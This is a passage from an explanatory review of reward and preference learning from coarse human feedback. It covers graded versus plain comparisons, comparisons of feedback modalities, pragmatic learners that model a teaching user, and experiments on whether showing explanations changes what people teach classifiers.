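| The same, with each pair weighted by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
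| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct test. Labellers gave both kinds of feedback on three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Prices led to the preferred model more often, and nearly always did when the two methods disagreed. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the advantage.

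The other rows come from training a real language model on the 25,000 pairs. Training on prices barely changed how often the model ranked the better answer higher, and both methods did little better than a coin toss, but it did change which pairs the model got right. The model trained on prices did better on high-priced pairs and worse on questions of style, as you would expect if it was giving up low-priced improvements for high-priced ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the advantage on price-weighted pairs ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points, depending on a training setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The two models were about equal on standard tests of knowledge.

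In a simulation where Whitfill and Slocum knew the true values, the model trained on preference strengths scored 50% higher on average than the one trained on yes-or-no answers. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the other model did after 14,000. The simulated strengths contained no errors, so these results are close to the best that such feedback could achieve.

### When grades only add noise

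Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they prove that throwing away the grades can improve a ranking. The reason lies in their model of how people grade. Let d be the true difference in value between two options, and let the reply k be positive if the person prefers the first option and negative if they prefer the second. The size of k, from 1 to K, is the strength they report. The probability of a reply is proportional to

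exp(φ(sign(k) × d) + ψ(k))

The function φ increases with the difference in value, so people are more likely to prefer the better option when the difference is large. With one choice of φ, the direction of the reply follows the noisy-choice model exactly. The function ψ depends only on the size of k and sets how often people use each grade.

Now suppose the person prefers the first option. Every possible reply is then positive, so every one contains the same factor, exp(φ(d)), and this factor cancels:

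P(k, given that the first is preferred) = exp(ψ(k)) / (exp(ψ(1)) + … + exp(ψ(K)))

The true difference d no longer appears, so someone who picks the first option is just as likely to say "strongly" when the two are almost equal as when one is far better. In this model, grades give the learner no information beyond which option the person picked, and adding them up gives some votes double weight at random.

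Their formulas can be used to calculate how many more comparisons a tally of grades needs to be as reliable as a tally of plain votes. Suppose the grades are "slightly" (1) and "strongly" (2), and people say "slightly" two times out of three. When two options are close in value, the tally of grades needs about 12.5% more comparisons. If people pick the better option 90% of the time, it needs about 35% more. That two-to-one split is the worst possible for two grades. With four grades, a tally can need up to 56% more comparisons when the options are close.

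Plain votes are sure to do better than a graded tally only when there are enough of them. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with two options, the graded tally could do better when there were few comparisons, probably because plain votes tie more often.

How well the assumption fits real people is a separate question. Xu and colleagues support their model with winning margins in professional basketball, differences between film ratings, and GPT-4's scores for chatbot answers. In all three, large differences are rarer than small ones. This pattern supports their choice of ψ but doesn't test whether reported strength is unrelated to true strength. If the model were right about basketball, a far better team would win more often than a slightly better one but not by larger margins, which is hard to believe.

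Whitfill and Slocum's experiment also counts against the assumption. In the 48 cases where prices and choices disagreed, prices led to the right model much more often, which should not have happened if stated strengths were pure noise. Xu and colleagues have therefore shown that grades hurt when people's use of the scale has little to do with the options in front of them. A designer could check for this by giving the same pairs to several people. If they tend to say "strongly" about the same pairs, the grades contain information worth keeping.

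Xu and colleagues want a ranking, while Whitfill and Slocum want to settle trade-offs. Both users rank routes A, B and C in the same order, so the robot couldn't work out from even a perfect ranking whether to try the locked door.

A robot that learns value weights also needs more than their correct order. If it estimates the weight on speed as 0.55 when the true weight is 0.7, it ranks the two goals correctly and gets a perfect Kendall's tau. It will still propose the detour, because 0.55 is below the 0.6 threshold.

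### One rich reply and a full set of plain ones

A kind of feedback that conveys less per reply can still determine more as a full set. Comparisons are among the coarsest kinds of feedback, but Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that a complete set of them narrows the possible value weights more than a complete set of demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

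Their July 2026 paper is in machine teaching, a field that studies how a teacher who knows the answer can convey it with as little feedback as possible. They assume that value is a weighted sum and that the teacher makes no mistakes, so each reply rules out some weights, as the rejected detour ruled out every weight on speed below 0.6. The teacher has conveyed more when fewer possible weights remain.

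A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, but it doesn't show which of two worse routes the user would prefer. A correction compares two routes with the same start, and an emergency stop compares a route with the same route cut short. All of these are special cases of comparing two routes, so someone who has compared every possible pair has already given all the information that the other kinds of feedback could provide.

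Stated this way, the result is less surprising than it sounds. Larian and colleagues also have to assume that the other kinds of feedback leave at least one comparison undecided, since otherwise comparisons would do no better than they do. In practice, no one will compare every pair of routes.

With only a few replies, the order reverses. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a small grid with two features. Demonstrations ruled out the most weights at every number they tried. A single demonstration ruled out most of them, because it compares the best move with the alternatives at every step. Comparisons ruled out weights more slowly and came close to demonstrations only after about 15. Corrections and stops levelled off early, because further replies mostly repeated the same information. This matches the simulations by Jeon and colleagues, in which demonstrations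 started quickly and then stalled.

The situations the learner asks about can matter more than the kind of reply it gets, as in the earlier case of a map with no gold nearby. Larian and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that first chooses a varied set of environments and then chooses the feedback within them. In one set of grid worlds, it taught weights that led to perfect behaviour in layouts the learner had never seen. It did so with each of the four kinds of feedback, using four to seven layouts on average. The same amount of feedback drawn at random did worse every time.

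In a second game, the robot had to avoid lava, and it learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons. Two routes picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, while the stops tended to come just before the robot stepped into the lava. However, the simulated teacher in these experiments knew the exact weights, which few real users do.

A learner can use more than one kind of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings from 1 to 5 and emergency stops. It uses a separate formula for each kind to calculate how likely a person's reply would be under a given reward function. It then looks for reward functions that make all the replies likely, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

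In a grid world, each kind of feedback left different gaps. Demonstrations gave reliable values along the demonstrated path but little information about anywhere else. Comparisons covered more places but could overrate those that the robot only passed through. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops showed what to avoid. Combining all four kinds produced the best or nearly the best behaviour in four of six tests, which covered three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks.

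But that learner also had more feedback in total, so Baur and colleagues repeated the tests, giving every combination the same number of replies. On the control tasks, mixtures still did about as well as the best single kind of feedback, or better. On the grids, with 64 replies in total, the mixture of all four kinds scored between 46 and 62, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible. Comparisons alone scored between 59 and 75. The best pair scored higher, reaching 99 on one grid with demonstrations and ratings.

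Ratings gave the learner no consistent advantage over comparisons in this test, even though a five-point rating can carry more than twice as many bits. The simulated ratings also depended on how good the behaviour was, unlike the strengths in Xu and colleagues' model. With 64 replies each, ratings alone scored 62, 65 and 59 on the three grids, and comparisons alone scored 59, 70 and 75. Only the gap on the third grid is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and it favours comparisons.

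Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner is wrong about how people make mistakes. They made the simulated comparisons almost random while the learner still assumed they were fairly reliable. With comparisons alone, its score on one grid fell from 80 to 20. Part of that drop must come from lost information, since even a learner that knows the answers are nearly random can learn little from them. With all four kinds of feedback, the learner kept 90% of its score. It also kept at least 90% when the ratings or the stops were faulty instead. Faulty demonstrations did far more harm, cutting the combined score to between 38% and 50% of its normal level on two grids, although the learner had seen only one demonstration on each.

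## What the learner gains by modelling a helpful teacher

A learner can often get more from a reply if it reads the reply pragmatically, asking why a helpful teacher chose it over the others available, instead of treating it only as a verdict on the proposal. People do this when they listen to each other. In an example from Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues' *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, and Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all. "Some" doesn't rule out "all", but a helpful speaker who had eaten them all would have said so.

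### Working through one reply

The same reasoning works with two buttons. Suppose the corridor robot assigns equal probability to speed weights of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.82, and the user judges the detour that loses 4 points of speed and gains 6 of exploration. With β = 1, users with those weights would accept the detour 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

A literal learner applies Bayes' rule to these percentages. If the user accepts, the learner's probabilities for the three weights become 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and its uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits.

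Now suppose the user knows how a literal learner would react and picks replies to teach it. Write L(w | r) for the literal learner's belief in weight w after reply r. In one simple model, the teacher chooses each reply with a probability proportional to the square of the belief it would produce in the true weight:

T(r | w) ∝ L(w | r)²

If the true weight is 0.38, accepting leaves the literal learner with a belief of 0.60 in the truth, and rejecting leaves it with 0.07. After squaring, the odds are 81 to 1, so this teacher accepts about 99% of the time. A pragmatic learner then applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's percentages:

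| | Weight 0.38 | Weight 0.60 | Weight 0.82 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal learner's belief after "accept" | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.35 bits |
| Teacher's chance of accepting | 99% | 50% | 1% | |
| Pragmatic learner's belief after "accept" | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.60 bits |

The robot can now infer from the same click that the weight is almost certainly not 0.82, because a teacher with that weight would hardly ever have accepted.

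The average gain can never exceed one bit, however the learner interprets the feedback, because there are only two possible replies. The reasoning could continue, with a teacher who anticipates the pragmatic learner and a learner that expects this. One more level raises the gain here to 0.67 bits, but further levels add nothing because a user with the middle weight still accepts half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the same hierarchy for robot helpers. In the problems it covers, a robot that reasons about a teaching human already reaches an optimal equilibrium, so further levels bring no improvement.

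### Learning from the lessons a teacher passes over

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, developed the general method behind the scouts' learning rule. In each round, the teacher gets 20 randomly drawn examples, and the learner reports its prediction for each one so that the teacher can follow its progress. The teacher then picks the example that should bring the learner closest to the truth.

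A literal learner only adjusts its weights to fit that example, while the teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples the teacher did not choose. The comparison uses the same extra term as the scouts, 2βη²(g − ḡ), where β corresponds to the scouts' β₂ and ḡ is now an average over the batch of examples instead of the possible replies. If β is zero, the learner assumes the teacher picks at random, and the extra term disappears.

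Yuan, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as the literal one if two conditions hold. First, the teacher must pick the example that the learner, after its literal step, would rate as the most helpful. Second, learning from that example instead of the runner-up must move the learner towards the truth. The learner therefore has to be roughly right about why the teacher chose that example. They need further assumptions to extend the result to a whole course of lessons, such as that a learner nearer the truth stays nearer after the best available lesson. Even then, they prove only that the teacher-aware learner is no slower, up to a small error.

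With computer teachers, the teacher-aware learner was much faster than a literal learner with the same teacher. Within 2,000 steps it was already converging, while the literal learner had made only limited progress on most tasks. The tasks included regression, image classification, simplifying equations and working out the rewards on an 8-by-8 map. The teacher-aware learner had an advantage even when it saw just one of the 19 rejected examples.

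Some of this speed may come from taking bigger steps. Every learner had the same step size η of 0.001, and β was typically around 10,000, which gives the extra term about 20 times the weight of the literal step. A literal learner with a larger η would have been a useful comparison.

The method can work even with an unhelpful teacher, as long as the learner models the teacher's motives correctly. In another test, the computer always picked the least helpful example. A learner that modelled this with a negative β could still learn steadily, while the literal learner barely improved.

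Then 20 university students taught both learners which tiles on five small maps were good, bad or neutral. In each round they saw ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile, and picked the most helpful one. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every map, though not as well as with a computer teacher. When software picked the arrows at random, the advantage disappeared and the results became much more erratic. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the learner over-interpreting random choices as deliberate.

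The students had an easier job than the scouts' users because choosing one of ten arrows can convey up to 3.3 bits, and the screen always showed the learner's current estimate for every tile. So the result is about teachers who can see those estimates.

### Steering with yes and no

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) studied pragmatic interpretation of feedback when users can answer only yes or no. Their system looks for the option a user wants by asking about one option at a time. Each answer affects what the system asks next, so a user who understands this can choose answers to steer it.

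Such answers can be false if taken literally. In one illustration, ten options lie along a line, with a small peak of good options towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. The system first asks about option six, which has only a 6% chance of a good result. A literal user would almost certainly say no, but a planning user says yes because that makes the system more likely to look near the higher peak next. A learner that takes this answer literally would overrate option six, while one that expects planning can treat it as a hint about where to look.

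The pragmatic learner uses a version of the noisy-choice model in which the value of a reply is the value of the questions it leads to. This lets the learner find out about options it hasn't asked about. With two unrelated options, a literal learner has to ask about both several times to find the better one. A learner that assumes its teacher plans perfectly needs only one answer, because a teacher who preferred the second option would say no to the first.

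Peltola and colleagues simulated searches among 100 words, with 30 questions per search. When the user planned their answers, the search improved even if the learner read them literally, and it improved more if the learner expected planning. But when the user answered literally, a learner that expected planning did much worse than a literal learner.

To guard against this, they built a learner that considers both kinds of user:

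P(reply) = (1 − α) × P(reply from a literal user) + α × P(reply from a planning user)

The mixture learner starts without favouring any value of α and estimates α from the user's answers. In the simulations, it did about as well as a learner with the right assumption, whichever kind of user it faced.

Ten students and researchers then tried the system with 20 words. Each word was the target once with each of two learners, the mixture and a literal one. In each round, the system asked 15 questions of the form "Is this word relevant?", and participants typed y or n. They did not know which learner they were using, and could win an extra cinema ticket if the system found the words quickly enough. The mixture learner asked about better words on average, and after 12 questions the difference was significant at the 1% level.

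This is direct evidence that pragmatic reading can help with yes-or-no answers from real people, but only ten people took part. The score also measured the quality of the words the system asked about, rather than how accurately it learned what someone values. The target was on the screen, as the mission was in the scout game, so nobody had to work out their own preferences.

### When people aren't planning

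Both studies found that a pragmatic learner does badly if it assumes people plan in ways they don't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asked whether it is safer to assume that people are teaching or acting literally.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it's allowed. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching, so if they stay on the pavement, it concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion may be wrong if the person is literal, because they might have taken the pavement even though grass was allowed.

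The opposite mistake, taking a teacher literally, is less serious because the robot's conclusion is too weak but still in the right direction. Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share a goal, a literal robot with a teaching human never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

The corridor detour shows the ranking. Count one bit whenever the learner's belief in the true weight doubles and minus one whenever it halves. The averages are then:

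| Learner | User | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 0.60 bits |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.54 bits |
| Literal | Literal | 0.35 bits |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.23 bits |

Each step down the table has a one-line proof. A pragmatic learner is by definition the best match for a teaching user, so a literal learner can't do better with that user. A teaching user tailors feedback to a literal learner, so they do at least as well with that learner as a literal user would. A literal learner is by definition the best match for a literal user, so a pragmatic learner can't do better with that user.

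In this example, the learner gains 0.06 bits from pragmatic reading if the user is teaching and loses 0.12 bits if not. Pragmatic reading therefore helps on average only if more than about two thirds of users are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and others had collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the person points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people earned points only for their own walk. Others were told a learner would watch them, and they also earned the points the learner later scored.

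As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just walking than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching. Assuming literal behaviour was therefore the safer choice for both groups.

One reason is that not everyone told to teach does it the way the model expects. The teaching model fitted only 70.0% of people better, and the literal model fitted the rest better. In simulations, this mix reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

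They tried to fix the pragmatic robot with a mixture of the two models, much like the one Peltola and colleagues used. The mixture predicted people's behaviour far better, but the robot's conclusions didn't improve. A mixture was an easy remedy in Peltola's simulations because every simulated user followed one of the two models exactly. But the ten human users in Peltola's study also did better with the mixture. Yes-or-no answers may leave people fewer ways to depart from a model than a walk across a grid does.

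A robot that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can draw worse conclusions about their values. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small invented dataset in which one set of values is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes they are equally common. A model that predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly leaves that mistake in place, while a less accurate model happens to cancel it out. So a designer choosing between literal and pragmatic reading needs to check how often each one recovers the right values, as well as how well it predicts replies.

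### What strategic replies require of the teacher

Users can achieve much of the gain from teaching by answering more consistently, without knowing what the learner believes. In the detour example, 0.19 of the 0.25 bits gained come from the user's better replies, and the rest from the learner's pragmatic reading of them. A user whose weight on speed is 0.38 should always accept, because accepting raises the robot's belief in 0.38 whatever it believed before. Similarly, a user whose weight is 0.82 should always reject.

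The user in the middle has a harder choice. Suppose the true weight is 0.60, and the robot gives the three weights probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it leans too far towards speed. The user can correct this by accepting the detour. If they don't know which way the robot leans, they may reject it instead. The robot's belief in the true weight then changes from 0.30 to:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
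|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Pragmatic learner | 0.50 | 0.14 |

As before, the user needs only one bit of knowledge about the robot. But the difference between the right and the wrong reply is more than twice as large with a pragmatic learner, because the learner assumes that the user knew which way it was leaning and replied accordingly.

This creates a problem for the view that a few simple replies are enough. If its supporters argue that people can judge each proposal without understanding the learner, then the learner should take each reply literally and do without the extra information. If they argue instead that a click carries more information than it seems to, because people choose their clicks to teach, then people need some idea of what the learner believes. Peltola and colleagues accept this and conclude that systems should be understandable and predictable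 to their users, partly so that the learner's model of those users stays accurate.

The scouts read every reply pragmatically, so knowing their estimates should have been especially useful to users who were choosing replies strategically. This makes the scout result harder to explain if users were doing that, and it supports the earlier suggestion that most were simply judging routes.

### Teachers with an outdated picture of the learner

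A learner can also use its model of the teacher to decide what to tell them. Two studies from 2026 did this, both with richer channels than accept and reject.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. They expected people to keep choosing cards that resemble the rule, such as red and blue ones for a rule about colour, and to neglect cards that would eliminate other rules. Their learner looks for signs of this habit and estimates what the teacher wrongly believes the learner knows. For example, if someone seems to be teaching that the rule is about shape, the learner might reply that the rule could still be about how the shapes are filled.

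The analysis covered 30 people, who each taught three versions of the learner. People chose significantly more informative cards with the version that modelled their beliefs. The other two versions could also make two statements at a time, but only about their own uncertainty.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) lets the teacher make up the comparison as well as answer it. When the learner chooses the questions, it has to do so before it has the answers, so it gains at most one bit per yes-or-no answer on average. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out, for example, three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits. The extra information comes from the choice of pair, which is itself a reply with many options, so the limit on yes-or-no replies still holds.

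To choose pairs well, the teacher has to know what the learner has already ruled out. If the learner has learned D bits that the teacher doesn't know about, a pair that the teacher expects to deliver b bits may deliver as little as b − D, assuming error-free replies. In simulations, well-informed teachers needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set accuracy, compared with 1.6 when the learner chose the questions. Four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons needed 1.1. This fell to about 0.95 when the learner began each turn by showing the new teacher whatever would best correct the teacher's beliefs about the learner.

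The gains were smaller with people. In the study, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a computer teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final accuracy was highest when it showed people what they were likely to have missed. It was 0.30 standard deviations higher than when the robot showed nothing and 0.24 higher than when it showed a summary of its beliefs. But final accuracy also reflected the computer's lessons. In the participants' own rounds, showing people what they had likely missed was still 0.24 standard deviations better than showing nothing, but it was not significantly better than showing the summary.

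Participants also completed rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni did not analyse those rounds. They therefore did not test whether people teach faster by making up their own comparisons than by answering well-chosen ones.

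## Whether explanations change what people teach

In Mirenzi and Admoni's study, people taught slightly better when the robot showed them what they had probably missed. This suggests that poor teaching might generally be improved by showing people what the learner believes or why it made a proposal. An explanation doesn't change the learner directly, so it helps only if people reply differently after reading it or if it gives them something new to reply to. In the scout game, the longer explanations improved users' knowledge of the scouts but didn't detectably improve their teaching.

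Most experiments that have tested whether explanations change what people teach used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, such as emails into folders. These tasks have right answers, so they measure how well people convey facts rather than their values, but they let researchers check exactly how much the learner improved.

### When only labels reach the learner

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, had 36 online workers teach a program to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The program showed them profiles from US census data, with details such as age, job and education. Twelve people saw only the profile, 12 also saw the program's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five details that influenced it most, including the direction of each one's influence.

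The program selected the profiles for which its predictions were least certain. Every reply amounted to a label, above or below $80,000, and the program retrained after each one. Each person gave 20 labels to an early version, trained on only two examples, and 20 to a late version, also trained on 200 correct labels.

| | Profile only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
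| Early version: gain in accuracy | 13.7 points | 11.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Early version: labels that were right | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early version: labels that matched its prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Late version: gain in accuracy | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Late version: labels that were right | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late version: labels that matched its prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

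The early version learned significantly more than the late one (p < 0.001), but the gains did not differ significantly between the three groups. The early figures look slightly better for people who saw only the profile. With 12 people per group, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so explanations could have helped or harmed the teaching substantially without this experiment detecting it.

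There is also a reason to expect little benefit from explanations. A person's income doesn't depend on the program's prediction, so a participant who knows the income should give the same label whatever the program's reasoning. Explanations could help only participants who were unsure, by making a bad prediction easier to recognise. Participants often were unsure, and their labels for the late version were right only 54–59% of the time. A label with that error rate can carry at most about 0.02 bits of information. The program kept selecting the profiles that were hardest for it to classify, and people found them hard too. Bıyık and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by preferring questions that people can answer reliably.

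Explanations did help people judge how good the program was. On a five-point scale, trust among people who saw explanations rose from 2.4 for the early version to 3.0 for the late one, while it fell in the other two groups. The difference from the profile-only group was significant (p = 0.03). A teacher could use that judgment to decide when to stop teaching.

People could also write comments, which the program ignored. Those who saw explanations left 258 comments on 480 profiles, and 142 of these contained usable feedback. In 81 comments, people wanted a detail to count for more or less, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked the program to drop a detail, add one or reverse the direction of one. In 12, people ranked details against each other, and in 10 they pointed out that one detail depends on another, for example that working hours matter less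 in farming. The other 11 were about how the bars added up or how the explanations had changed.

By contrast, people who saw only the prediction wrote mostly about the customer's job. So explanations changed what people tried to teach, by drawing their attention to details they might not have raised themselves. None of what they tried to teach reached the program, because a label can't express that the answer is right but marriage counts for too much.

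### Drift towards the model's answer

People's labels matched the early version's predictions 55% of the time when they couldn't see the predictions, and 63% when they saw them with an explanation. Agreement would rise by this much if people copied the program about one time in six and otherwise judged as before. For the late version, the same calculation gives a copying rate of nearly one time in four.

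Copying is worse than ordinary carelessness because a copied label feeds the program's own guess back to it as if a person had confirmed it. The early version was at first right only 50–55% of the time, so many of its guesses needed correcting.

The drift seems to have depended on how much people knew. Everyone had answered 20 practice questions beforehand. People who had done well in practice labeled more accurately when they saw the explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, while people who had done badly labeled less accurately (p = 0.03). Low scorers who agreed with the program were also more likely to be wrong if they had seen an explanation (p = 0.05). The matching result for agreement in general was weaker (p = 0.10). One plausible reason is that people who know the subject can spot a bad argument, while others find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with a chart.

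This pattern needs a larger study, because only 12 people saw explanations. Ghai and colleagues also tested several traits and outcomes and dropped non-significant interactions from their models, which makes chance findings more likely. They found no significant harm to what the program learned.

### When people can correct the reasoning

Kulesza and colleagues tested explanatory debugging with EluciDebug, a prototype that looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It showed the words behind each prediction and the number of messages in each folder, which also affected the result. People could add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change how strongly a word pointed to either sport. The program updated at once and marked what had changed.

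Forty people used this version for 30 minutes. Another 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could teach only by filing messages. Both versions began with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unsorted ones.

| | Filing only | Explanations and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | none | 34.5 |
| Words removed | none | 8.2 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
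| F1 of the program people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 of a program that considers every word but learns only from labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few others there. People who could correct words trained a better program than people who could not, with about a quarter as many labels, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much.

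The last row shows the opposite result. Kulesza and colleagues later used everyone's labels to train a program that could use every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. This program did better with the larger number of labels. So when labels take little effort and the program can use everything in them, a patient teacher with no explanations may do better.

One group had both explanations and richer feedback and the other had neither, so people might have done just as well with a box for typing in important words and no explanations. There is one hint that explanations also improved the labels. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups using only their labels, after the same number of actions, people with explanations were never behind. People chose which messages to file, so those with explanations may have chosen more useful ones.

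The gain in understanding is also less clear than it looks. In the test, people saw three short messages that a program had learned from and had to say why it would classify new messages as it did. Only those who had used explanations could also consult a chart of the program's important words. Most of their advantage came from words with no obvious link to a topic, where they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8. The chart would have helped them find such words.

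Across all 77 people, those who understood the program better also tended to train a more accurate one, with a correlation of 0.28. But the group with explanations did better on both measures, so this correlation could appear even if understanding didn't affect anyone's teaching.

### Varying explanations and replies separately

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback independently, using the same kind of hockey and baseball emails. Half of the participants saw the three words that had counted most in each prediction. Within each half, a third of the people could not give feedback, a third gave the correct label, and a third named the three words that should matter most. The researchers ran the experiment twice with 180 people each time, once with a program that was right 76.5% of the time and once with one that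 was right 94.4%.

The program did not learn during the session, and the experiment was mainly about frustration, trust and expectations. Afterwards, however, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the program and measured how much its accuracy improved:

| | Labels for 20 emails | Three words for each of 20 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Weak program (76.5% at the start) | 7.1 points | 9.7 points |
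| Strong program (94.4% at the start) | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

For both kinds of feedback and both programs, seeing explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points. With about 30 people in each group, the spread of the results for the weak program implies a margin of error of about 1.4 points for words and 0.7 for labels. Explanations might have added a point or so to the 9.7-point gain, but probably not much more. This is better evidence of a small effect than the income experiment provides, because the groups in that experiment were too small to rule out much.

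The channel view predicts this result, with a gain from the wider channel and none from explanations. But the advantage of words over labels depends partly on how the researchers used the words. They raised a word's weight by 20% for the sport the person chose and lowered it by 20% for the other, and a different percentage could have given a different result.

This experiment also gave explanations little chance to help. People could already tell hockey from baseball. When the researchers tested this separately, 91% of the answers were right, 1% were wrong, and the rest were "not sure". And the program stayed the same throughout, so nobody could follow its progress and adjust their teaching.

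Explanations influenced which words people chose. With the weak program, 28% of the chosen words were ones it had highlighted, compared with 21% for people who never saw the highlights. With the strong program, the figures were 52% and 40%. People again drifted towards the model's choices, but here the drift did no visible harm, perhaps because several words in an email identify the sport equally well.

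With the weak program, explanations made people more frustrated, and being able to reply made them less frustrated. Frustration isn't a measure of teaching, though it could make people stop teaching. Their expectations may matter more. Of the people who couldn't reply to the weak program, 47% still expected it to improve, and some thought it would learn from its mistakes by itself, which would give them less reason to correct it.

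### Judging the explanation itself

A learner can also ask for a yes-or-no judgement of its explanation instead of its behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces one such method, REVEALE, for learners that infer a reward function from ranked routes.

Their example is a self-driving car whose training data includes dogs crossing the road, but only with people. The car learns to stop in these scenes. It might have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. Approving or rejecting what the car does in these scenes can't show which rule it learned, because all of them make it stop.

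With REVEALE, a tester picks a scene and asks the car to explain the reward it assigns there. The car shows how much each feature contributed. If dogs on their own contributed nothing, the tester can reject the explanation even though stopping was right. The car then explains another reward function that fits its data and asks which explanation is closer to what the tester has in mind. It rules out the reward functions that conflict with the answer and repeats the process until its explanations pass every test.

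Each reply still carries at most one bit, but it answers a question that no verdict on the car's behaviour in those scenes could. Mahmud and colleagues argue that if value is a weighted sum and the pairs of explanations are random, each choice rules out half the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99% of them. They acknowledge that real explanations may not be random, and their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

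In five simulated worlds, adding ranked routes eventually stopped helping, because the new routes came from the same limited situations as the old ones. Feedback on explanations improved the learner's predictions in situations it hadn't seen, but the form of the explanation mattered. One form showed how much each feature counted but not whether it counted for or against. In the dog example, a car taught with these explanations lost 15.6 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a car with no feedback on explanations and 2.0 for the best possible result.

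No people took part, and the simulated tester always compared explanations correctly. The income experiment gives some idea of how real people might do. Participants rated explanations higher when the program's prediction was right (p < 0.01), so they could tell good reasoning from bad to some extent. But a few could not make sense of a chart whose bars all pointed to a high income while the program predicted a low one. They had overlooked a separate bar for the base rate, which is low because most people earn less than $80,000.

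### Telling people what the learner is unsure of

A learner can also explain what it doesn't know. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues described a framework that identifies neglected features, such as how close a coffee cup comes to a laptop, by how much they vary across a person's demonstrations. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. Watching the robot also reveals what it has learned, so naming the neglected feature seems to help more than leaving people to notice it themselves.

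An October 2026 experiment by Merker and colleagues bears more directly on coarse feedback, because people could only choose between two movements. Each pair came with a message that named the features in doubt and asked people to focus on them. Although each choice gave the robot only one bit, these explanations significantly improved the values it recovered, and they helped more when combined with the corrected starting belief described earlier.

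Some of that improvement may come from a change in how the robot learned. After giving an explanation about one feature, the robot assumed that people had ignored all the others and left them out of the noisy-choice formula. If the explanation was about distance from a person, the formula compared the two movements on distance alone.

Narrowing the question in this way makes a reply easier to interpret but loses some information. If only distance is in doubt and the person follows the instruction without error, their choices show whether more distance is better, but not how much extra time it is worth. If people ignore the instruction and keep weighing everything, the robot will treat a choice they made for other reasons as evidence about distance.

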